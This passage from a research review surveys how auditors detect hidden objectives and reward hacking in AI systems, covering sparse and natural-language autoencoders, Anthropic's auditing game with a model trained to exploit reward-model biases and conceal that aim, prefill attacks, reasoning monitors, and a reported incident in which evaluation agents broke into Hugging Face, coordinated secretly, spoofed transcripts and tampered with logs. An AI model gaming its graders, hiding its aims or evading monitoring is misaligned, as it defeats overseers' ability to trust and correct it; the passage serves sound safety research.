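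Cooke and colleagues also warn that the edits may include changes too subtle for a radiologist to see. This seriously limits a test of hidden cues, since networks can recognize race in images that radiologists can't even identify as X-rays. The generator learned from X-rays taken at a single hospital in Boston, so its edits might reproduce that hospital's contrast or sharpness along with the disease.

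## Auditing language models with planted flaws

A language model's shortcut may not correspond to any part of its input. If a chatbot flatters people because flattery earned high scores in training, its prompts contain nothing like a hospital tag for an attribution map to highlight. Many researchers who audit these models therefore examine their internal computations, but they disagree about how much to expect from this approach.

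Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the optimistic case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He argues that behavior is poor evidence about deception because a deceptive system would behave well during testing, and he compares such testing to asking people whether they are terrorists. Interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, might catch what such a system hides. Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" with a high chance of detecting lying, power-seeking and other faults, and he would bet strongly that the field will get there within five to ten years. Anthropic aims for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei worries that progress may still be too slow, because he thinks enormously capable systems could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

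In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues against a view he used to hold. He agrees that faking internal computations seems harder than faking good behavior, but objects that people who make this argument hold behavioral tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Current tools miss some features and lead researchers to misread others, and nobody has a ground truth to check them against. Finding no sign of deception also doesn't prove that there is none. Nanda doesn't expect current approaches of either kind to be highly reliable for superintelligent systems, by which he means something like a 99.9 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe. He recommends combining many imperfect checks, including interpretability.

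The two positions are closer than the titles suggest. Nanda originally argued against the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, but edited his post after noticing that Amodei doesn't explicitly say this. Both want more interpretability research, and they differ mainly on how reliable interpretability can become. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarized Nanda's view as being that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

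### From pixels to features

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers at every layer, called the model's activation for that token. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model represents more concepts than the list has numbers and so mixes them together.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation $a$ as a sum of a few fixed directions:

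$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $f_i$ is how active that feature is. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction in which nearly all the $f_i$ are zero. To interpret a feature, researchers read the texts on which it is most active. If those are all recipes containing chocolate, they might label it "chocolate in recipes". According to Amodei, Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but even a small model may have a billion or more concepts. An auditor who searches the features can therefore miss a concept because the autoencoder has no feature for it.

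An attribution method can then assign credit to features instead of pixels. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe the version that they use at OpenAI. They begin with a prompt and a completion (the model's answer) that shows some unwanted behavior. Let $L$ be the loss on that completion, which is lower when the model considers the completion more likely. To measure how much a feature contributed, one could set it to its average value and see how much $L$ rises. But their autoencoders typically have about two million features, and each would need its own run of the model. They estimate all the effects from a single gradient instead:

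$$\delta_i = -\,(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

The first factor uses $g$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation, to measure how sensitive the loss is to the feature. The second uses $\bar a$, the average activation over many prompts, to measure how far the feature is above its average. The result is then averaged over the tokens of the prompt.

In a hypothetical example, a feature is 2 units above its average and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.2, so its attribution is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Resetting the feature to its average should raise the loss by about 0.4, which would make the completion about two-thirds as likely.

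This is close to Integrated Gradients with a single step, and it has some of the same weaknesses. The estimate is poor when the gradient changes between the feature's average and its actual value. Dupre la Tour and Mossing suggest Integrated Gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation for those cases. As with the hospital tag, a feature scores zero when it is at its baseline value, which here is its average.

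Features have an important advantage over pixels because researchers can average a feature's scores over many prompts to reduce noise. A feature keeps the same direction in every prompt, whereas the same pixel can be bone in one X-ray and background in the next.

### Active features and influential features

Ranking features by how much their activity differs between a faulty model and a sound one is simpler than attribution, but it can pick out features that don't cause the fault. Suppose a feature for medical vocabulary is 5 units more active in the faulty model but has no effect on whether its advice is harmful. A feature for recklessness is only half a unit more active, but each unit lowers the loss on harmful answers by 1.2. Ranking by activity puts medical vocabulary first. Attribution multiplies each difference in activity by how much a unit of that feature lowers the loss, so it scores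 medical vocabulary at zero and recklessness at 0.6.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared the two rankings on a model that was trained on inaccurate health advice and became harmful in unrelated areas too. They collected 35 pairs of completions, each with one harmful and one acceptable answer to the same prompt, and ranked features by the difference in attribution. Because both answers follow the same prompt, the activations are identical and only the gradients differ. The method therefore doesn't need a sound model for comparison, which the auditor of the hand X-rays didn't have.

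To check the rankings, the researchers steered with each ranking's top 100 features, adding a feature's direction to the activations or subtracting it while the model wrote. GPT-5 graded the results. Attribution's top 100 included more features that could make the faulty model behave better or a sound model behave worse, and its features had a larger average effect. The result was the same, using 148 pairs, for a second model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have.

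The same feature ranked first in both cases. It was most active on heated political argument, and steering with it produced provocative and often violent language. The feature increased misaligned answers by 53 percent in the first case and undesirable endorsements by 40 percent in the second.

These results support using attribution to explain a fault, but they are weaker evidence that it can discover one, because the researchers had to collect examples of the bad behavior first. An auditor who hasn't yet seen the model misbehave has no pairs to compare.

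### A blind test at Anthropic

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find an undisclosed flaw in a model. One team at Anthropic trained a flawed version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and four other teams audited it without knowing anything about its training or its flaw.

The flaw was a form of specification gaming. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which scores the chatbot's answers by imitating human ratings. The reward model is a proxy for what people want, as cost was for illness, and it makes mistakes. Marks and colleagues wanted a chatbot that did whatever it predicted reward models would score highly, even when it predicted that users would object.

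They invented 52 mistakes for reward models to make. In their fiction, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there, and penalize answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The training then had two stages:

1. The model read artificial documents, such as news articles, paper abstracts and company memos, about an Oxford study that had supposedly discovered these biases. At this point it knew about the biases but did not exploit them more than before.
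2. The team trained it to exploit 47 of the 52, first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that really had those 47 biases.

A model might learn 47 odd habits without having any general aim, so the team tested it on the five biases it had never practiced, and it exploited those more often too. The team also showed it a set of news articles, one of which reported a new bias, such as a liking for unnecessary code blocks, and asked it about a different article. The model tended to adopt the new bias in its answer, and did so more than when the article attributed the preference to other groups, such as mathematicians. Versions that had never read the artificial documents did this much less.

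By default, the model sometimes revealed its aim. To prevent this, the team made one of the 52 biases a strong one against answers that mention flaws in the training process. They also trained the model not to reveal its aim when asked questions designed to expose it.

To win, a team had to explain how the model's strange habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself exploited known reward-model biases, and identify more than 90 percent of those biases. The times in the table are how long teams took to discover that the model knew about the biases.

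| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Hours with someone working | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | A feature for reward-model bias | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Same as Team 1 | Odd behavior, then the same kind of feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no autoencoders | Revealing answers, then keyword search | 6 | 10 |
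| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find it | More than 14 | More than 70 |

All three successful teams eventually found the artificial documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the 4.5 million text sequences in the pretraining data they received. Team 1 was one person, who gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the most active features. After almost 200 features, the auditor reached one that was active on text about reward-model bias. The examples for that feature included the artificial documents.

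Team 2 talked to the model and listed its odd habits, such as adding a film recommendation to an unrelated answer. The team found a feature that became active when the model changed the subject in this way, and looked at similar features. It then wrote a prompt describing the habits it had seen, and the eighth most active feature on that prompt was one for reward-model bias.

Team 3 used a prefill attack, in which the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The opening resembled private notes and broke off after "I should remember not to mention". In hundreds of continuations, the team noticed references to reward models and an Oxford study. It found the documents by searching for an invented name that recurred in them, just before it was going to search for "reward model", which would also have worked.

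Team 4, a group of researchers from outside Anthropic, identified fewer than 15 percent of the model's 52 biases. The team came close, for example when the model rated its own tendency to flatter at 8.5 out of 10. The task was possible with conversation alone, since the model would describe all 52 biases when asked about the Oxford study by name. But the team never learned that the study existed.

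### What the sparse autoencoders added

The times in the table are weak evidence of which tools are best, because there were so few teams and their sizes differed so much. Team 1, whose time makes the autoencoders look very effective, existed only because its member had already succeeded. Anthropic had planned a single team with autoencoders, but one auditor in New York found the documents in 90 minutes, before most of the California members were awake. The organizers separated that auditor from the others, who became Team 2 and took longer than the team without autoencoders.

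Marks and colleagues later found that Team 1's discovery didn't require access to the audited model. They used a small, publicly available model to search the training data for text similar in meaning to Team 1's sentence, and the 20th result was one of the artificial documents. The autoencoder may therefore have served as a complicated way to search the training data.

It did more when the researchers gave the model a transcript that showed an odd habit, such as chocolate in an unsuitable recipe. The active features then led to the documents, while searching the data for similar text usually failed. The researchers also examined the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a chat. They found 83 features that were active there in more than 90 percent of 100 ordinary conversations, and two of these represented reward-model bias. An auditor with no particular suspicion could read through all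 83. But the researchers thought of checking the marker only after they had seen such a feature there, so a blind team might not have tried it. Attribution could miss these two features if its baseline were an average over similar conversations.

Marks and colleagues also steered features and ranked them by their effect on the odd behavior. Large changes identified the bias features better than small ones, which is a bad sign for gradient methods because a gradient describes only very small changes. The effect was also often in the wrong direction. Making the model's reward-bias features more active sometimes made the biased answer less likely, for reasons the researchers didn't understand. Ranking by the size of the effect worked, but they knew to ignore its direction only because they already knew which features they were looking for.

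Behavioral methods did well in comparison. With Team 3's prefill attack, 11 percent of answers mentioned reward models or the training that uses them, and 16 percent described specific habits, even though the model had been trained on such attacks. When the researchers had the model continue ordinary text about "the assistant" instead of answering in a chat, 11.4 percent of the continuations revealed important information about the biases. Adding random noise to the activations worked less than 1 percent of the time.

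### Descriptions in plain language

Both successful uses of autoencoders relied on training data that contained the artificial documents. In later experiments at Anthropic, automated auditors failed when the autoencoder was trained on other text. This is a serious limitation because a flaw that arises by accident may have no document that describes it.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried a different approach. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a short written description. The second, $R$, has to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training reduces the average error:

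$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert h - R(V(h)) \big\rVert^2$$

The researchers report how much of the variation in the activations the descriptions preserve, which is

$$1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

This score is 0 if $R$ does no better than always outputting the average activation $\bar h$, and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

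This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. Without preparation, the copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained them on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. To check whether the two copies were using a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French and reordered their points. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

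The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a short rhyme about a rabbit, one description quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. General themes are more often right than specific details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several nearby tokens. These findings cover claims about the text, which anyone can check. A claim about what the model believes could be wrong in the same way, but it can't be checked against the text.

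Unlike attribution, this method describes what an activation contains but doesn't measure how much any part of it affected the answer. To test for an effect, the researchers edit a description, turn the original and edited versions back into activations, and steer the model with the difference between them. In the rhyme example, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and made matching changes to other words. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

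They used the same technique in a small test of specification gaming. The instructions to Claude Opus 4.6 contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions did. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steering the model with the difference made odd answers more common. But the behavior depended on small details of the setup, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

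### The same flaw without its training data

For a harder test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the flawed Haiku model. This time the auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model they chose because it didn't know about the original game. Neither the natural language autoencoder nor the sparse autoencoder had trained on the artificial documents. An agent succeeded if its report showed that the flawed model knew it was exploiting documented reward-model biases.

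Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports on a method that describes a model's activations in words. Without access to training data, auditing agents that used it found the planted flaw 12 to 15 percent of the time. Agents without it succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions of the model's activations that referred to this as a known bias of reward models.

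Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which contained the artificial documents, did well by searching for "reward model", and the new method's descriptions didn't help them. Agents that also had the later training data did worse, because they expected the fault to be in that data and spent their time searching it. The descriptions did raise these agents' success rate. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any condition.

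The new method can find a planted aim without access to the documents used to plant it, which no earlier tool had done reliably, but it still failed at least 85 percent of the time. If each audit had an independent 13 percent chance of success, a developer who ran ten would get at least one correct report about 75 percent of the time. The developer would also get eight or nine wrong reports and, in a real audit, would have no known answer to check them against.

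The researchers' knowledge of the flaw also helped in two ways. They read the activations just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of autoencoders trained on activations two-thirds of the way through the network often mentioned particular biases but not reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which they thought the earlier rules undervalued. This change favors the tool they were testing, though it may be fair.

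### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, to investigate problems that nobody had planted.

An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, as though the model were treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, which might have been the cue, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced vodka with champagne. In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions kept naming the language that the model later used and hardly mentioned others. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched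 the training data and found such examples.

This example supports auditing a model's internals before release more strongly than any of the medical examples do. The cause was unknown, the descriptions suggested where to look, and the training data confirmed the suspicion. But the fault itself was easy to notice because the answers were in the wrong language.

In a second case, the researchers gave the model a calculation whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that instead. An attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how features affect one another and the output, supported this. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.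 The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

The third finding is about whether the model recognized safety tests. A model that does may behave better during them than in real use. Anthropic reports that the descriptions showed signs of this awareness in 16 percent of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26 percent for SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and less than 1 percent for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

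Nobody can observe directly whether a model thinks it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure of this awareness changed when it should. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one of 50 randomly chosen tokens had a description that indicated a test. Steering the model toward the idea of a test raised the measure in all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged in all 11 cases. These checks suggest that the measure tracks something real, but the percentages mean little because sampling more tokens would raise them. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the method found less awareness than the model openly expressed, because few of the sampled tokens came from the relevant passage.

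The method is also impractical to apply to every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, because each activation needs a description hundreds of tokens long. Auditors therefore have to choose which tokens to examine, much as they have to choose which heat maps to examine.

### Detectors trained on examples of reward hacking

If auditors know what kind of gaming to expect, they can train a detector for it. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) did this for three open models with seven to eight billion parameters. They fine-tuned one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another entirely on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit the way a task is scored, for example by stuffing them with keywords.

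Their detector passes the activations from the last four layers through sparse autoencoders. A simple classifier then estimates, for each token and layer, the probability that the activation comes from the reward-hacking version. The detector averages these estimates over the answer, or over the written reasoning if there is any, and flags the answer if the average is at least 0.5.

The researchers tested the detector on versions it had never seen, which were trained on a mixture of ordinary and reward-hacking examples. The table compares the detector's verdicts with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers. The F1 score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hacks that the detector catches, and a perfect score is 1.

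| Reward-hacking share of training data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The detector's average estimate rose with the share of reward-hacking data. The signal was strongest early in the reasoning in Llama but grew toward the end in Qwen, so a monitor that stopped reading early would do worse on Qwen.

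These scores are encouraging but hard to interpret without knowing how many answers were hacks. If 82 percent were, a detector that flagged every answer would have an F1 score of 0.90. It's also unclear what the perfect scores for the ordinary versions measure, since those models should have produced almost no hacks.

The detector could itself be using a shortcut. Its training activations were labeled by which version of the model produced them, not by whether the particular answer was a hack. The two versions had learned from different datasets, which probably also differed in style and subject. A classifier could separate the versions by those differences, and its estimates would still rise with the share of reward-hacking data. Giving both versions the same prompts removes differences in the questions but not in what the models had learned. The detector's agreement with GPT-4o is some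 evidence against this explanation, though Wilhelm and colleagues acknowledge that relying on an AI judge may make the results less reliable.

Even if this detector works as intended, it needs a version of the model that someone has deliberately trained to cheat. It therefore tests for a known kind of flaw, just as a heat map of a tagged X-ray tests whether a model relies on a tag the auditor already suspects. Wilhelm and colleagues used a single reward-hacking dataset, so their results don't show whether the detector would catch other kinds of cheating.

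### Looking inside the reward model

An auditor could also examine the reward model itself and look for mistakes that a chatbot might learn to exploit. Attribution seems easier here because the output is a single score. The last step of a typical reward model is linear, so its score is exactly the sum of contributions from each layer's components:

$$r = b + \sum_{c} w \cdot h_c$$

Here $h_c$ is what component $c$ adds to the final activation, $w$ is the fixed list of weights that turns the activation into a score, and $b$ is a constant.

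*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared these contributions with an intervention test on two open reward models, using about 695 pairs of better and worse answers for each. The test replaced a component's activity on one answer with its activity on the other and measured the change in score. If attribution identified the important components, both methods would rank the components similarly. The average rank correlation was −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other, so components with more credit did not generally have a larger effect on the score when replaced.

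The contributions add up exactly to the score, but a component can also affect the score by changing what later components do, and others may compensate when it changes. An auditor who read only the contributions could easily blame the wrong part of the model. This result concerns whole components, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding that attribution picks out useful features. That finding also came from checking attribution scores by intervention.

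### How far a planted flaw resembles a natural one

A planted flaw can leave traces that a naturally occurring flaw would not. In the auditing game, hundreds of documents explicitly described the Haiku model's aim, appeared next to one another in the data, and reused the same invented names. The model was trained on them in a separate stage after its normal training, and 2.4 percent of its samples mentioned the biases even when the prompt was empty. Marks and colleagues accept that real flaws probably come from a mixture of influences that no document states, and that keyword searches of real training data are unlikely to find them.

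The successes that depended on the documents are therefore weak evidence that audits can find natural flaws. These include Team 3's keyword search and the results from the sparse autoencoders, which had learned their features for reward-model bias from the same documents. The later result with natural language autoencoders is better evidence because neither the tool nor the agent had the documents. But the model had been trained on them, so it had a phrase, "reward model biases", for what it was doing. A model that had learned by trial and error to get high scores from its graders might have no such phrase for the tool's descriptions to repeat.

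The game may have been too hard in one respect, because the researchers had trained the model to conceal its aim, and a model with a natural flaw might not do that. But that training was short, and a commenter on Nanda's post pointed out that companies put far more effort into making their products sound friendly and harmless. If that effort also teaches a model to say nice things about itself, questions and prefill attacks would work less well on real products than they did in the game, and examining internals would be relatively more useful.

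The auditors also knew they were looking for something. The instructions mentioned "potentially concerning" behavior, and those words led Team 1 to the answer. No team received a sound model, so the game and the later benchmark measure misses but not false alarms. Several teams pursued false leads. Two investigated why the model acted as if the year were 2025, which was a harmless side effect of the artificial documents, and some searched for coded messages in the atomic numbers and population figures it often added. A team given a sound model and a deadline might have reported a quirk like these as the flaw.

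The Russian answers from Claude Opus 4.6 show that a natural flaw can have a cause as specific as a planted one, and that auditors can trace it. But the auditors had a strange answer to start from, as they did with the Haiku model, which put chocolate in the wrong recipes. Neither case fully tests the harder problem of auditing a model that games its objective while every answer looks normal.

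## How specification gaming by agents has been found

An agent can appear to play a game normally while relying on a signal its designers never meant it to use. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) built such agents on purpose in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of every frame in three Atari games (Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders). The brightness of these pixels indicated the move an expert agent was most likely to make. One group of agents learned to copy the expert from these frames. A control group learned from frames with random hint pixels, so those agents had to rely on the game itself.

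All the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play. They then made saliency maps by blurring one small region of the frame at a time and measuring how much the agent's preferences among its possible moves changed. If $\pi(I)$ is the list of scores the agent gives to its moves, and $I'_{ij}$ is the frame blurred around location $(i,j)$, the saliency of that location is

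$$S_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert \pi(I) - \pi(I'_{ij}) \big\rVert^2$$

As an invented example, suppose an agent scores three moves at 2, 0 and 1. Blurring the hint pixels changes the scores to 0, 1 and 1, which gives a saliency of 2.5. Blurring an empty corner changes only the last score, from 1 to 0.9, which gives a saliency of 0.005.

In all three games, the maps clearly separated the two groups. The control agents' frames also had hint pixels, so the experiment tested for false alarms as well as misses. The test was otherwise easy, because the cue appeared in the same place in every frame and the researchers knew where to look. They could also have identified the agents that relied on the hint pixels by scrambling those pixels and measuring the drop in score.

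Thirty-one students watched videos of a hint-reading agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them, and were asked which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Video only | Video with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 11 | 18 |
| Hint-reading agent | 15 | 8 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

With the maps, 21 of the 31 students also recognized that the hint-reading agent mainly used the hint pixels. As in the husky experiment, everyone saw the explanations second, so some of the improvement could come from a second viewing. Even with bright dots at the top of the screen, 13 students did not pick the better agent.

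### Maps of ordinary game agents

Greydanus and colleagues also examined agents without planted cues. Their best Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 percent of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. According to the maps, the agent responded to little besides its own paddle while it lined up the shot, and hardly at all to the ball. The team concluded that it had learned a precise series of moves that worked because this opponent always behaved the same way. From watching the agent play, they had thought that it lured the opponent toward the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top.

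If this is right, the map exposed a strategy that the score and the video didn't show. But the method blurs only the current frame, and these agents had a memory of earlier ones, so an agent that had tracked the ball and predicted its path might also react very little to the blur. Shifting the ball in mid-rally or changing how the opponent moved would have helped distinguish the two explanations, but the paper reports neither test.

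In Ms. Pac-Man, researchers first noticed a poor score. Attribution maps then showed that several partly trained agents followed the corridors they had cleared of dots and ignored the ghosts. This led the researchers to look at the rewards, where they noticed that an agent received no penalty when a ghost caught it. The agents played badly, so they weren't gaming the objective. The maps did lead the researchers to a weakness in the objective, but they still had to read the reward rules to find it.

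Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used saliency maps to explain game agents and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to refute. They proposed turning each explanation into a prediction about what would happen if the game were changed, and tested three kinds of saliency map this way on Atari games. They concluded that saliency maps are better for exploring than for explaining.

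If a Breakout agent's maps highlight the gap in the wall, this might be taken as evidence that the agent has learned to dig a tunnel. One way to test that claim is to move the gap to the other side and leave everything else unchanged. If the agent understands tunnels, both the highlighting and the play should move with the gap. If the highlighting stays where it was, the agent may have learned a location, as the network that told stars from moons did. Lapuschkin and colleagues ran a similar test by pasting the horse tag onto a sports car, and the result supported their claim about the tag. For their interpretation of the pinball agent's strategy, they had evidence from recorded games but not from an edited table.

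Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, tried to make the maps themselves easier to read. They studied an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from rewards, to play CoinRun. In this game a character crosses platforms and obstacles to reach a coin. The team used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of activations $A$ as a product of two smaller ones:

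$$A \approx WH, \qquad W \ge 0,\; H \ge 0$$

Each row of $H$ is a pattern of internal activity, and $W$ records how strongly each pattern is present at each location. Because neither matrix can have negative entries, the patterns can only add together, and many turned out to correspond to objects in the game. The researchers then attributed the agent's estimate of its future reward and its choice of moves to these objects.

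Attribution that identifies objects is much more useful than a blurry patch of color. When an agent failed to get the full reward, researchers could go through the episode step by step and see which object had affected its decisions. In one case, an obstacle had been temporarily hidden from view. They also found moments when the model detected an object that wasn't there. The researchers already knew about the failures and used attribution to explain them.

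CoinRun later provided a well-known example of an agent with the wrong goal. The coin normally sits at the end of the level, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" earn the same reward. When other researchers tested agents on altered levels, the agents headed for the end instead of the coin. This test distinguished the two goals, whereas an attribution map that highlighted the area around the coin on an ordinary level would have fitted either one.

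Methods developed for image classifiers may also work poorly on agents. *Interpretability in Action* (2024), a study of an agent that plays Minecraft, cites Hilton and colleagues' observation that these methods often fail on agents trained by reinforcement learning from images.

### Language models that write down their plans

Agents trained to play games usually stumbled on loopholes while trying things at random. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that language models now often reason about how they will be evaluated, then deliberately take a forbidden route to a high score. This behavior is more worrying but, for now, easier to find, because a language model working on a long task usually leaves written reasoning as well as a record of its actions, while a pinball agent leaves only its moves.

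In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had a second language model read the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini while it worked on programming tasks. This caught reward hacking far more effectively than checking o3-mini's actions and outputs alone. The monitor could be a weaker model, GPT-4o, and it did not need access to activations or to be told which test o3-mini would try to cheat on.

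Behavioral tests can also be broad. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks with natural opportunities to cheat. A model could skip a required check, work out the answer from information stored near the task, or interfere with the code that evaluates it. Some tasks stand alone, and others form chains that imitate longer jobs. As in an intervention test, somebody must first think of the opportunities. But the benchmark is less specific than looking for a hospital tag, because an opportunity to skip a check doesn't determine how the model will use it.

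### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating their cybersecurity skills with ExploitGym. This incident is a better test of how people discover gaming than an auditing game is, because no one had planted the behavior.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, there were more than 70,000 messages in total, and 700 of the agents took part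 in the attack.

OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators concluded from the records that the agents instead mainly wanted to understand how ExploitGym's scorer worked. In his summary, Greenblatt says that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across the benchmark. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept such cheats.

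The right fix depends on why the agents broke out. A developer who thought they were looking for the solutions might lock the solutions away and rerun the evaluation, but agents trying to find out how the scorer works would still have a reason to break out.

The evidence consisted of messages, transcripts and written reasoning, and it is hard to see how attribution could have replaced it. An attribution method explains one output of one model. This attack, like the pinball agent's trick, was a sequence of actions, but it involved a huge number of outputs from hundreds of agents over several days. Attribution might have helped with a narrower question, such as whether an agent's stated reason for a particular step influenced that step.

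According to noze, 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, and Greenblatt says the agents tried to tamper with logs. One of the investigators, in remarks reposted by The Code, a newsletter archive, thought they had reached a fairly good overall understanding of how the agents reasoned about helping one another, about deception, and about whether anyone wanted them to do this, but expected such work to get harder. The team also used AI systems to help read the records, and relied on them because it had no strong reason to think they would sabotage the inquiry.

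According to *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026), other recent incidents left a great deal of evidence in written reasoning, logs and other records, which made them much easier to notice. Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 also began with visible behavior, the model's answers in the wrong language.

### Finding the motive without the weights

According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. The investigators would ask what motives drove the behavior and how training produced them. Outsiders usually can't read a commercial model's activations, so they can't attribute its behavior to internal features.

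Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models*, explored how much outsiders can learn anyway. They studied GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro as agents playing tic-tac-toe and chess against a computer, using only the public interface through which developers send requests to the models. Their main tool was resampling. A researcher takes a transcript that ends in a hack, goes back to one of the model's steps, and lets the model continue many times from that point. In its simplest form, the effect of a step is

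$$\Delta = P(\text{hack} \mid \text{step kept}) - P(\text{hack} \mid \text{step replaced})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model cheats in 40 of 50 continuations when the transcript includes its decision to look at how the game stores the score. When the researcher replaces that decision with an ordinary move, the model cheats in 10 of 50. The effect is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.08, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

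Resampling is an intervention test on a transcript. Investigators read the transcript to choose which step to test, as they would use a heat map to choose which part of an image to cover, and then resample to measure how much that step matters. One of the paper's main conclusions is that the models' reward hacking resembles a cost-benefit analysis. Kroiz and colleagues call their findings preliminary and acknowledge that closed weights limit what anyone can establish. Resampling can show that a step made cheating more likely, but not what the model internally represented when it took that step.

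*Why do models task game* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a pattern of behavior instead of a single incident. Cheating might be a crude habit, or the model might have misunderstood what the user wanted. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended on what it believed about oversight and the grader's ability, and on whether it would get points for partial success. This counts against a crude habit, which shouldn't depend on the model's beliefs about its grader.

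A model that predicts a capable grader may do the task as intended during an audit before release, then cheat later when it predicts a weak one. An attribution map made during the audit would not show the cheating, just as a map of an untagged X-ray would not show that a model relies on tags.

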